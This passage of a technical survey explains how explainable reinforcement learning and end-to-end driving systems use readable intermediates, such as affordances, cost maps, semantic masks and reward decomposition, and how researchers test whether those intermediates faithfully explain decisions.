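# Explaining reinforcement learning and driving policies through human-readable intermediate representations

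## Policies, intermediates and what counts as an explanation

Explainable reinforcement learning is a field of AI research that tries to make the choices of trained decision-making systems understandable to people. These systems play games, steer robots and drive cars, and most are neural networks, whose internal numbers mean nothing to a reader. Some researchers therefore build the system to compute something readable between what it observes and what it does, such as a distance, a map of the road, a forecast, a graph of causes or a sentence. This is called an intermediate representation, or intermediate. Whether it explains a decision depends on how the system uses it, so the same readable output may explain one car's decision but not another's.

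### How a system learns to act

In reinforcement learning an agent, the program that makes the choices, learns from the consequences of its own actions. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard terms. At each step the agent is in a state, which a list of features describes. It takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, a single number that scores the immediate result. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The action value, or Q-value, is the expected total for one particular action:

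Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the state, a is the action the agent takes now, r₀, r₁, … are the rewards of successive steps, and E is the average over everything that may happen if the agent takes a and then follows its policy.

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian at the kerb and can either brake or keep its speed. The numbers in this example are invented. A second at full speed earns a reward of 2, a slow second earns 1, and a collision earns −100 and ends the drive. The discount factor is 0.9, and only the next three seconds count. Braking makes the first second slow and removes the danger, so its action value is 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 = 4.42. If the car keeps its speed, there is a 5% chance that the pedestrian steps out and is hit during the second of the three seconds. The expected reward for that second is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3.1, so the action value of keeping speed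 is 2 − 0.9 × 3.1 + 0.81 × 1.9, or about 0.75, and the car should brake. If the chance were 1%, the action value of keeping speed would be about 4.49, and the car should keep its speed.

A policy that has learned all this may output only the word "brake", or at best the two totals, 4.42 and 0.75, with no reference to a pedestrian. A passenger would want to see the 5%, but that figure doesn't have to appear anywhere in an ordinary network.

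Agents usually estimate such sums from experience rather than calculating them from known probabilities. Q-learning, a common method, starts with a rough estimate of each action value and corrects it after every step. The agent adds the reward it just received to the discounted value of the best action in the new state, then moves its old estimate a little towards that total. When there are too many states to list, as with camera images, a neural network supplies the estimates.

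Most driving networks begin differently, with imitation learning. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, describe the procedure: engineers record what the sensors registered and what a human driver did, and train the network to produce the same driving. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write it as the minimisation of an average loss over N recorded examples,

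(1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ))

where oᵢ is an observation, yᵢ is the expert's action or path, π is the policy and L measures the mismatch. No reward appears in this formula. A purely imitative policy therefore has no action values that anyone could quote as reasons. Many recent developers add a later stage of reinforcement learning, with rewards for safety, comfort and progress, so both vocabularies now apply to the same cars.

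A network trained to imitate a human who always keeps to the middle of the lane never sees how to get back there. Once its own small errors carry the car towards the verge, it meets situations that its training data did not contain, and the errors grow. Tampuu and colleagues call this the distribution shift problem, and it affects the choice of test, discussed below.

Both kinds of learning can be used for end-to-end driving. In *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) use the term for systems that turn raw sensor data into a motion plan. Modular pipelines instead treat detection and motion prediction as separate tasks. Stanley, the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles, ran on about thirty software modules. In a modular pipeline, an engineer can trace a bad manoeuvre back to its source, such as an object that the perception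 module missed. A single network loses most of this traceability, but not necessarily all of it. Tampuu and colleagues' definition doesn't limit the network's outputs or the number of training stages, so it allows a readable intermediate representation partway through the network.

The single network can also have an advantage when a hidden car's headlights reflect off other objects in the dark. It works from the whole image, so it can learn to use the reflection, whereas a module that passes on only a list of object positions discards it. Narrowing a network to a few readable quantities risks losing useful information in the same way.

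### Built in, or computed afterwards

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) divides explanations by when they arise. An intrinsic explanation comes from a model built to be interpretable, such as a decision tree. A post-hoc explanation comes from analysis after training, such as fitting a simpler model that mimics the original or computing a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output.

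Readable intermediates are mostly built-in explanations, but they cover only part of the policy. Suppose a network outputs the distance to the car ahead as 12 metres, and a fixed rule brakes when that distance is below 15 metres. A reader can see why the car braked given that output, but still can't see how the earlier layers computed it from pixels.

Knowing when an explanation was produced also helps little in judging whether it is true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by humans and then comments on the decisions of another component. It is trained to produce convincing text,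 and nothing in that training guarantees faithfulness. They regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst outcome. That seems right for a car, since the explanation will reassure people when they ought to look closer.

Such a generator can be built into a driving network from the start of training and still be unfaithful. Conversely, a method applied after training can provide direct evidence of what causes a model's decisions. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) gave trained driving models a module that breaks their internal activity into concepts, meaning named properties of a situation that a person can understand. They found that altering individual concepts changed the driving decisions, and they used such corrections to improve the driving.

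### Where the intermediate sits

The car in the pedestrian example might display the line "chance of stepping out: 5%". Its designers could have connected that line to the network in three ways.

In a bottleneck design, the network estimates a few quantities, and the part that chooses between braking and driving on receives only these. Tampuu and colleagues describe such driving systems, which predict affordances, quantities that bear directly on what the car can do, such as its position in the lane and the distances to surrounding cars. A conventional planning algorithm turns them into steering and speed. If the car misbehaves, an engineer can check which affordance was wrong. However, a number can carry information beyond what its label describes, a problem called leakage.

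**The intermediate is an input to the decision, but not the only one.** The part that chooses receives both the 5% and the camera image, or a compressed form of the image. Many driving vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and output both text and a planned path, work this way. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, examined two families of them, AutoVLA and Alpamayo, in which the path depends on both the written reasoning and the scene. A diagram of the architecture cannot show how much each contributes. Training may have taught the network to rely on the text, or to ignore it because the image is enough. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that when testers inserted contradictory reasons into two driving VLAs, the path stayed almost unchanged as long as the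 model also had the camera or the car's recent motion. Manalu and colleagues, using a different test, found that the content of the reasoning had some effect in one of the two.

**It sits beside the decision.** The network computes internal features from the image. One branch turns them into a driving action, and another turns them into the 5%. Removing the second branch after training does not change how the car drives. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists the usual outputs of such branches: detected objects, labelled image regions, depth and predicted motion. Training on these extra tasks can improve the features both branches share, and Tampuu and colleagues point out that an error on the extra task may reveal a gap in those features. If the side branch misses the pedestrian, the driving branch may have lacked the information too. But a correct 5% does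 not show that the car braked because of it.

In some systems, it is unclear whether the written reasoning affects the driving plan. In ORION, another driving VLA, the planner works from an internal vector called a "planning token" and does not take the emitted text as input. But the language model produces that vector after its reasoning, so the text may still have influenced it, and only an experiment can show whether it did. OmniDrive is a clearer case because its planning head does not take the reasoning as input at all. Manalu and colleagues left it out of their study for that reason.

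Two limits apply however designers connect the intermediates to the policy. First, someone must know the domain well enough to choose the intermediates in advance, and even a long list will miss cases because the right response depends on context. A ball rolling into the road calls for braking in a residential street, but perhaps not on a motorway. Second, some decisions depend on so many components that no short explanation covers them. Researchers who study minimal sufficient explanations, the smallest sets of reasons that are enough to determine a decision, try to measure this difficulty.

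### Does performance survive?

Puiutta and Veith describe a trade-off that much of the literature assumes: simple, transparent models perform worse, and complex models perform better but are harder to explain. Their first example does not fit this neatly. Verma and colleagues trained a neural network to race in a car simulator, then searched for a short readable program that imitated it. The network drove faster laps, but the program steered more smoothly, coped better with noise and blocked sensors, and did better on tracks not used in training. The program received ready-made symbolic inputs rather than camera images, so the comparison leaves out interpreting images, the hardest part of driving. Still, performance covers several things, and a readable design can do worse on one and better on another.

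Comparing the readable system with an otherwise similar one that lacks the intermediate shows how the intermediate affects performance. The game score is usually an adequate measure for a game-playing agent, but driving results depend heavily on which test is used.

In an open-loop test, the network receives recorded scenes and proposes a path, which the tester compares with what the human driver did. The network never actually drives. The two usual measures are average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE). A planned path consists of points w₁ to w_H, one for each future moment, and the comparison path has points v₁ to v_H:

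ADE = (1/H) Σ ‖wₜ − vₜ‖

FDE = ‖w_H − v_H‖

If two four-point paths are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 4 metres apart at successive moments, the ADE is 1.5 metres and the FDE is 4 metres.

A closed-loop test gives the network control of the car, in a simulator or on a road, so its decisions affect what it observes next. Testers count completed routes, collisions and departures from the road. Only this kind of test exposes the errors that build up through distribution shift. Open-loop scores are a poor substitute. Tampuu and colleagues report an experiment by Codevilla and colleagues, who scored 45 driving models both ways. The mean squared error of the predicted actions correlated with success in closed-loop driving at only r = 0.39, while absolute error correlated at above 0.6. Yang and colleagues add that two paths can be equally close to the human's while one involves needless hard braking.

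Popular benchmarks differ in whether they test driving in a closed loop. In the first version of NAVSIM, the network plans once from recorded data, and the simulator plays the plan forward for a few seconds while the surrounding scene does not react. Yang and colleagues class it as essentially open-loop. Bench2Drive, which runs in the CARLA driving simulator with traffic that reacts, is fully closed-loop. Matching an opaque model on displacement error alone does not show that an interpretable design drives as well.

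### Does the decision depend on the intermediate?

To find out, the experimenter intervenes by changing one part of the model or its input, holding the rest fixed, and observing the action. In the pedestrian example, the experimenter would overwrite 5% with 1% and see whether the car now drives on. This test is most informative when information can also reach the decision through a side path. With a true bottleneck, the decision has no other input, so it is more useful to check whether the number measures what its label describes. If the output sits beside the decision, overwriting it cannot change the action.

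Editing text requires more care than editing a number, because a network may react to any change of wording. Manalu and colleagues edited each model's written reasoning, for example by reversing its decision, and had the model plan again from the altered text. They also had it plan from a paraphrase with the same meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase from that of the edit. To judge the size of the remaining effect, they compared it with the change in path when they blanked the cameras. In a second experiment, they erased from the images the object that the model had named as its reason, then had the model write new reasoning and plan again.

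Manalu and colleagues use ADE and FDE to measure the distance between two paths from the same model, one before the edit and one after. A large value means that the edit changed the path a lot. It doesn't show whether the driving got worse, though readers who know ADE and FDE as error scores can easily read it that way.

No single test of this sort is conclusive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, notes that nobody can observe faithfulness directly. Researchers use proxy measures instead, which rest on different assumptions and give results that vary with the task and the model. If editing an intermediate changes the decision a lot, that is good evidence that the decision uses it. A small change is harder to interpret, since the model may have had the same information from elsewhere.

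### Do people predict or supervise the system better?

An intermediate can pass both of the earlier tests and still be useless to the person in the driver's seat. Puiutta and Veith tie interpretability to this kind of usefulness, saying that an explanation should enable non-experts to predict what the model will do. An experiment can test this by giving only some participants the intermediate, then asking everyone to predict the next action, spot a coming failure or take over the wheel in time. Asking whether participants liked the explanation or trusted the car more measures plausibility instead.

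Saulières cites Doshi-Velez and Kim's division of evaluations into three types, which helps in interpreting such results. An evaluation may use experts on the real task, lay people, or only a formal score, such as the length of the explanation. The third type is the easiest to run, but it cannot show that anyone understood the explanation. Of the 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières counted, 55 included a user study.

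## Driving networks with hand-picked intermediates, 2015–2020

The first driving networks with readable intermediates were bottlenecks. The network estimated a few quantities, and a short hand-written program used them to drive the car. By 2019 some researchers were using a map of the surroundings instead of a list of numbers. A map can describe more of the scene, but it can also make the cause of a decision harder to identify.

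### Thirteen numbers and a simple controller

In *DeepDriving*, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) looked for a middle way between two existing approaches. One detects every object in view, including many that are irrelevant to driving. The other maps the image directly to a steering angle, and it struggles because people act differently in the same situation. For example, some drivers follow a slow car and others overtake it, so nearly identical images come with contradictory steering angles.

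DeepDriving estimates thirteen affordances for motorway driving:

- the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the road;
- inside a lane, the distances to the two markings of that lane and to the far markings of the lanes on either side (four numbers), and to the car ahead in each of the three lanes (three numbers);
- on top of a lane marking, the distances to that marking and to the next one on each side (three numbers), and to the car ahead in the lanes to the left and right (two numbers).

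If a lane doesn't exist, its quantities become inactive. The network learned from 484,815 screenshots from 12 hours of human driving in TORCS, a car-racing game whose engine supplied the correct distances. While driving, the system receives only the front view and the car's speed.

The controller first checks whether the car is closing in on another car in its lane. If so, it moves to the left lane if that is free, otherwise to the right lane, and if neither is free it slows down. It steers towards the centre of the chosen lane:

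steering = C × (angle − offset / road width)

Here the offset is the car's distance from the lane's centre line. When the car must slow down for traffic, the gap to the car ahead sets the target speed:

target speed = v_max × (1 − exp(−(c / v_max) × gap − d))

v_max is the highest speed allowed, and C, c and d are coefficients that the designers tune.

Suppose the car is in the left lane of a two-lane road 8 metres wide. Another car is 15 metres ahead, and a third is 6 metres ahead in the right lane. This scene is invented, as are the values c = 1 and d = −0.1, which the paper does not give. There is no lane to the left and the right lane is not free, so the controller slows the car down. With v_max at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the target speed is 20 × (1 − exp(−0.75 + 0.1)), or about 9.6 metres per second (34 km/h).

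A positive steering command means left. The car is 0.4 metres to the right of the lane's centre, so the offset is −0.4. It already points 0.02 radians to the left, so the angle is −0.02. The command is C × (−0.02 + 0.4/8) = 0.03C, a slight left turn.

Anyone who has the thirteen numbers can repeat this calculation and work out that the car would have changed lanes if the right lane had been clear. But the numbers may be wrong. On tracks and with cars that were not in the training data, the network's estimate of the gap in the car's own lane was off by 4.7 metres on average. In the example, an error of up to that size would put the target speed anywhere from 24 to 42 km/h. The explanation would still describe correctly how the controller chose the speed, but it would give the wrong gap.

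Chen, Seff and colleagues report that the system drove in the game without collisions. A network that mapped images directly to steering often hit the cars ahead, even on the track where it had trained. But that network learned from about 80,000 images, a sixth as many as the system used, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the affordances. The researchers also tested distance estimates on real street images, but all the driving took place in the game.

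### City driving with route commands

At a junction, the "distance to the centre of the lane" depends on which way the car is going to turn. *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments* (Sauer, Savinov and Geiger, 2018) handles this by giving the network a command from a route planner to go straight, left or right. The network has a separate group of outputs for each command and uses the group that matches the command it receives.

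Only two of its six affordances, the car's angle to the road and its distance from the centre line, depend on the command. The other four are the distance to the car ahead, the number on a speed sign, whether there is a red light, and whether an obstacle requires an emergency stop.

The controller has five modes and uses the most urgent one that applies. From least to most urgent, they are cruising, following another car, slowing down when well over the speed limit, stopping for a red light, and stopping for a hazard. Sauer and colleagues published the thresholds, so a reader can check a decision exactly. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 km/h, and the network gives a probability of 0.95 for a red light and 0.6 for a hazard. The hazard probability is below its threshold of 0.7, but the red-light probability is above its threshold of 0.9, so the controller brakes at 0.2 × 30/30 = 0.2 of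 the maximum force. If the hazard probability were 0.75, it would brake fully. The output doesn't show whether the hazard is a car or a pedestrian, because one yes-or-no quantity covers both.

Sauer and colleagues trained their network in one town of the CARLA simulator and tested it there and in a second town. On routes with traffic in the training town, the network succeeded 83% of the time, the same as a network that imitated driving without affordances. In the new town, under familiar weather, it succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 38% for the imitation network. The paper's reported improvement of "up to 68%" is the relative increase from 38% to 64%. Some of the gain may not come from the affordances, because the system also used several video frames at once and had a more elaborate controller.

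One failure shows the practical value of a bottleneck. On straight roads in the new town, the system did slightly worse than the imitating network (93% against 97%). The researchers traced this to one weather condition in which tree shadows across the street made the estimate of the distance to the centre line less accurate, and the car sometimes drifted off the road.

### Situations that no quantity describes

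A list of affordances can be correct and still lead to a bad decision. None of DeepDriving's thirteen affordances describes the cars behind. After overtaking, it waits for a timer to run out before it moves back in, on the assumption that it is faster than the rest of the traffic. On a real motorway, a faster car could be coming up in that lane, which would make the lane change dangerous even if all the affordance values were accurate.

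An engineer could fix this by adding a rear camera and a few more distances. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes a harder case in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), where a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lanes may be clear. Sauer and colleagues' system would detect no red light, no car in its lane and no obstacle directly in front, so it would keep cruising. Someone who inspected the six values afterwards would find no mistake. The designers could add "fire ahead" as a seventh value, but Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision, and there will always be more such cases.

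*Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) used hand-engineered affordances as the input to a reinforcement learning driver, but its stated ultimate goal was a version without them. Later work widened the vocabulary with labelled concepts, or had a program choose the concepts. Other researchers used maps instead of affordances.

### Scoring paths against a cost map

*End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021), first presented in 2019, introduced the neural motion planner. Its network takes ten successive lidar scans, which measure distances with laser light, and a detailed road map. It produces a cost volume, a stack of maps of the area around the car, one for each half-second over the next three seconds. Each map gives a cost for every position the car might occupy at that moment.

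A separate program then generates many paths that a car could physically follow, including straight lines, circular arcs and spirals, at different rates of acceleration. The planner adds up the costs along each path and takes the cheapest:

s* = argmin Σ cᵗ(sᵗ)

Here sᵗ is the car's position at moment t on path s, and cᵗ is the cost map for that moment. In an invented example, a van pulls out ahead, and the costs at three moments add up to 2 + 5 + 90 = 97 for keeping speed and 3 + 4 + 6 = 13 for braking, so the car brakes. A person can see that the difference comes from the third moment, and where the car would have been then. The maps can also show two separate low-cost regions, for example when staying in the lane and changing lanes are both acceptable.

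But the maps don't state why a place is expensive. Nor is a cost a probability, as the training method makes clear. Zeng and colleagues had no correct costs to train on, only records of where human drivers went. They trained the network to make the human's path cheaper than other sampled paths, by a margin. For each moment on an alternative path i, the loss is

[ĉᵗ − cᵢᵗ + dᵢᵗ + γᵢᵗ]₊

where ĉᵗ is the cost of the human's position, cᵢᵗ is the cost of the alternative position, dᵢᵗ is the distance between them, and γᵢᵗ is a penalty if the alternative breaks a traffic rule or hits another vehicle. The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. If the human's position costs 4 and a legal position 3 metres away costs 5, the loss is 4 − 5 + 3 = 2, and training pushes the two costs further apart. A cost of 90 therefore has meaning only in comparison with other costs.

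The network also draws boxes around other vehicles and predicts where they will go. A separate branch of the network produces the costs, and the planner uses only those, so the boxes and predictions don't explain its choices.

The researchers tested the planner on recorded drives from several North American cities. Within three seconds, 0.78% of its planned paths would have hit another vehicle, compared with 1.72% for an imitation network with the same backbone. The imitation network stayed closer to the human's path, with an error of 1.92 metres after three seconds compared with the planner's 2.35 metres, so it would have ranked higher on displacement error alone.

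Zeng and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the training removed, and the results suggest that learning to detect vehicles did little to prevent collisions. Without the traffic-rule penalty, the three-second collision rate was 1.42% for a version trained only to plan and 1.40% for one that also learned detection. Adding the penalty to the version with detection lowered the rate to 0.78%. Detection training did reduce the share of paths that touched a solid yellow line, from 3.85% to 3.26%.

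A year later, Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020) connected the two branches in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*. Their network predicts which parts of the road different kinds of road user will occupy, and the planner uses that prediction directly as a cost. When the planner penalizes a path because a vehicle is predicted to be there, a person can see that prediction in the same map the planner uses. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) instead learned a cost map from cameras alone.

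### A mask that shows the scene but not the decision

*Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Tomizuka, 2020) combined a readable map with a policy that learns from rewards. The agent drives in a CARLA town with 100 other vehicles. At each step it gains points for speed and loses 200 for a collision, with smaller penalties for speeding, leaving the lane and steering sharply. Driving at 6 metres per second on a straight road earns 5.9 points per step, so one collision cancels out about 34 steps of such driving.

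The network compresses a camera image and a lidar image into 288 numbers, called the latent state. It updates them at every step from the previous state, the last action and the new images. The policy chooses steering and acceleration from the latent state, and a decoder turns the same state into a semantic mask, a small overhead picture of the road, the planned route, the car and the vehicles around it. The simulator supplies correct masks during training, but the car can drive without them afterwards.

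The agent did far better than four standard reinforcement learning methods, which the researchers say hardly worked. They report the returns only as learning curves. A version that never learned to produce a mask also beat all four methods, so the mask can't account for the advantage. The researchers attribute the improvement to the compact latent state.

Over 10,000 frames, the decoded masks differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.032 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. An average this low doesn't rule out missing vehicles, because leaving out a vehicle that covers 20 of the mask's 4,096 pixels adds at most 0.005 to the error for that frame.

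The masks were more useful for diagnosing crashes. In one crash, the agent hit a vehicle at a junction, and the decoded mask showed no vehicle there, which the researchers suspect was due to the low resolution of the images. In another, a vehicle was partly blocking the agent's lane, but the mask showed it entirely within its own lane, where nearly all vehicles in the training data had been. Both masks suggest that the latent state lacked the right information, though the decoder could also have caused the errors. If the mask had shown the vehicle correctly and the agent had still hit it, the mask would not have explained the crash.

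Chen, Li and Tomizuka acknowledge this limit. They write that their method helps to explain how the model represents its surroundings, but that "it does not provide any intuition about how it makes the decisions". A third version of their agent comes closer to providing that intuition because its only input is the correct mask, although a person still can't see how the policy weighs the mask's parts.

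An intermediate representation can be easy to read without determining what the car does. The semantic mask is an example, since it isn't used to make the driving decision. The neural motion planner's costs do determine which path the car takes, but they don't explain why. DeepDriving's thirteen numbers are readable and determine the car's actions, but they omit anything its designers didn't think to include.

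### Why later planners let learned features through

Passing only detected objects to a planner has drawbacks that a longer list of objects doesn't fix. Zeng and colleagues point out that the usual score for a detector counts every vehicle equally, although a nearby car that may cut in matters much more than a distant one. It is also hard to pass the uncertainty of a detection to the planner.

UniAD, a 2023 planner, offered an alternative that many later systems built on. It detects and tracks road users, maps the road, predicts motion and plans a path, all in one network. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) explains that its modules exchange learned vectors called queries. A query can carry information that a bounding box can't, perhaps a hint that a parked car is about to move. People can still inspect the boxes and the road map, but these don't show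 everything the planner uses. *AutoMoT* (2026) describes a later variant, PARA-Drive, that runs the tasks in parallel on shared features, so it produces its readable outputs alongside the plan, not as inputs to it.

In such a system, a correct map no longer shows what the planner used. In *MAP* (2025), researchers switched off the outputs of individual modules in an existing planner and found that its planning got only marginally worse. They suspect that it had never made good use of those outputs. But in *Perception in Plan* (2025), another planner did worse when it lost access to image features, bird's-eye-view features or features of other road users, and losing the bird's-eye-view features hurt most. This is evidence that the planner needs information about the road, but because these features are learned, it doesn't show that the planner depends on anything a person could read.

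Current planners differ in how much readable structure they keep. *MOJITO* (2026) criticises the one-way route from perception to planning as an information bottleneck and gives its planner direct access to detailed sensor features. *NTR* (2026) belongs to a "perception-free" family that drops the detection and mapping tasks. *UniTeD* (2026) keeps both tasks and generates the map, other road users and the car's path together. It reports 90.2 out of 100 on the first version of NAVSIM, where the surrounding traffic doesn't react. Extending its generation method from planning to perception raised the score by 0.7 points. So readable outputs need not make a planner worse, but the score doesn't measure whether the path depends on them. It also can't be compared with the results from 2015 to 2020, which came from different tests.

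In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that what matters is whether developers train and evaluate intermediates in ways that support safe planning, and that having intermediates no longer distinguishes these systems.

According to Waymo's 2025 account, the parts of its model pass learned features to one another, while a compact, readable description of objects and road layout remains available for safety checks and simulation. Its 2026 account describes a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Both accounts come from the company, and neither reports how often the layer blocks a path. The description of objects and roads could help explain why the system rejected a path, but not why the driving model proposed it.

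## Reinforcement learning agents that predict named outcomes, 2019–2020

DeepDriving's thirteen numbers describe the current situation, such as the gap to the car ahead. A reinforcement learning agent instead compares the expected future results of its actions, but an ordinary agent summarizes the results of each action in a single action value. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at Oregon State University and their colleagues built agents that compute this value from several named predictions. The first agents predicted different kinds of reward, and later ones could predict any outcome that a designer defined.

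### One action value for each kind of reward

Designers often build a reward by adding up several things they care about. The reward for agents playing the video game Dota 2, for example, combined more than ten measures, including kills, deaths and net worth. In 2019 Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed giving the agent these parts separately. It learns an action value Q_c for each kind of reward c, and takes the action with the highest total:

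Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

A preference for action a over action b then splits into named differences:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = Σ [Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, b)]

The car approaching a pedestrian has an action value of 4.42 for braking and 0.75 for keeping its speed. Its reward has two parts, points for progress and a penalty of 100 for a collision. If the car keeps its speed, it can expect 2 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.81 × 1.9, or about 5.25, points for progress and a penalty of 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

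| Kind of reward | Brake | Keep speed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 4.42 | 5.25 | −0.83 |
| Collision | 0 | −4.50 | +4.50 |
| Total | 4.42 | 0.75 | +3.67 |

Braking gives up 0.83 points of progress to avoid an expected penalty of 4.5 points. The 5% chance of a collision still isn't stated, but anyone who knows the penalty and the discount factor can calculate it.

The agent chooses by adding up these same numbers, so the table leaves nothing out of the comparison. It can still mislead if a component predicts the wrong future, and that depends on the training method. After each step, the agent moves each component towards

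r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward of that kind, s′ is the new state and a′ is the action that the update assumes will come next. An earlier method called HRA, which its developers designed to speed up learning, assumes for each component the next action that is best for that component alone. Decomposed SARSA uses the action that the agent actually takes next in training, even if it is a random one taken to explore. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead used decomposed reward Q-learning, which finds the action with the highest total and uses it for every component.

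They compared the methods in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. The HRA agent reached the cell directly below the best treasure, then kept walking into the wall until the game ended. Its component values showed why. Taking the treasure ends the game, so the gold component gave that move no credit. For walking into the wall, the gold component counted the reward for fetching the gold next, while the treasure component counted the reward for taking the treasure next. Walking into the wall therefore always had the higher total.

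Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that with decomposed reward Q-learning, each component converges to its correct value under the best policy if the agent keeps its values in a table and tries every action in every state often enough. They had no such proof for neural networks, but their network's components came very close to the true values in Cliffworld, which is small enough to calculate those values.

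The components also revealed problems that a single total would have hidden. In Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it safely, designers help the agent learn by adding shaping rewards, which are extra points for things like low speed. The researchers found that these rewards dominated the trained agent's decisions. Even near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the agent preferred its main engine because of the points for speed and for distance to the pad. In the HRA agent, some components that could only bring penalties had large positive values. The researchers traced this to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. It had produced small positive errors early in training, and later updates amplified them.

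### Do reward bars help people?

Experts made all of these discoveries by examining their own agents. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested the method on 124 people, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which a tank had to attack one of the objects around it. The agent learned six kinds of reward, one each for damaging and for destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

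All four groups of participants saw the game and the agent's actions. One group saw nothing more, one also saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, which showed the predicted reward of each kind for each action, and one saw both the maps and the bars. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's action, then saw what it did along with their group's explanation. At the end they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions for four basic ideas, such as that the agent tried to maximise its score.

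The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005), but neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. With the groups pooled, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than people who hadn't (p = 0.012), while the result for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). But half of the groups in each pooled comparison had also seen the other explanation, so the result for reward bars doesn't show that bars alone are enough. The researchers also assigned whole sessions of one to six people to a group, but their tests treated every participant as independent, which may make the p-values slightly too low.

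The reward bars helped less with prediction. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. People predicted each action before they saw its explanation, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At three of the decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the longer account of the same experiment, reports that both groups with reward bars did better than the groups without them at the three decisions involving enemy tanks. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, which surprised most people, and the bars made this easier to notice. However, people who saw the bars also reported higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency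 maps (p = 0.007).

A flaw in the agent shows that an explanation can be faithful and still predict the agent's behavior wrongly. The bars often showed large penalties for harming friendly units, even when the agent was about to attack an enemy. The researchers had trained it with decomposed SARSA, so its values allowed for the random attacks on friendly units that it had made while exploring. The bars correctly showed the values the trained agent used to choose actions, but those values still included penalties for random attacks it no longer made. Only eight participants noticed this flaw, and all eight had seen reward bars.

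### Predicting outcomes that earn no reward

Reward decomposition can explain decisions only in terms of the things that earn or lose points. Cart Pole is a standard test in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Every step earns one point until the pole falls, the cart leaves the track or time runs out. There is only one kind of reward, so the explanation would have a single bar. A game that rewards only winning has the same problem.

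Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, let people choose the outcomes instead. Their embedded self-prediction (ESP) model starts from a list of features F, each of which assigns a number to what happens at a given step. For each feature, the agent learns a generalized value function (GVF):

Q_F(s, a) = E[F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + …]

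This is the action-value formula with features in place of rewards. The features can have a different discount factor from the rewards, but Lin and colleagues used the same value for both in every experiment, so γ stands for both here.

What a GVF predicts depends on its feature. If the feature is 1 when the cart is in a safe part of the track and 0 otherwise, the GVF predicts roughly how long the cart will stay safe. If the feature is the change in the cart's position at each step, the GVF adds up the expected changes to predict how far the cart will move. If the feature is 1 only when the game ends in a particular way, the GVF is close to the probability of that ending. Lin and colleagues took most of their features from variables the game already provided, and added simple descriptions of how a game can end.

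Unlike the semantic mask, these predictions are not a side branch. In an ESP model the action value comes from them alone:

Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

The combining function C is a neural network that maps the predictions to a single number. It never receives the state, so the predictions form a bottleneck. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the kinds of reward and C adds up the predictions. If the features' discount factor were zero, the GVFs would equal the features' current values, and the agent would choose actions based on a description of the present, as DeepDriving's controller does.

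### Training the predictions and the policy together

The agent mostly takes the action with the highest value and sometimes a random one. It stores each step with its reward and features, and learns from random batches of stored steps. As in a standard deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by Q-learning, it keeps an older copy of its networks to calculate the numbers it should learn towards. For a stored step from state s to state s′, one update works as follows:

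1. The older copy finds the action a* with the highest value in s′.
2. The prediction network moves its estimate of Q_F(s, a) towards F + γQ_F′(s′, a*), where Q_F′ is the older copy's prediction.
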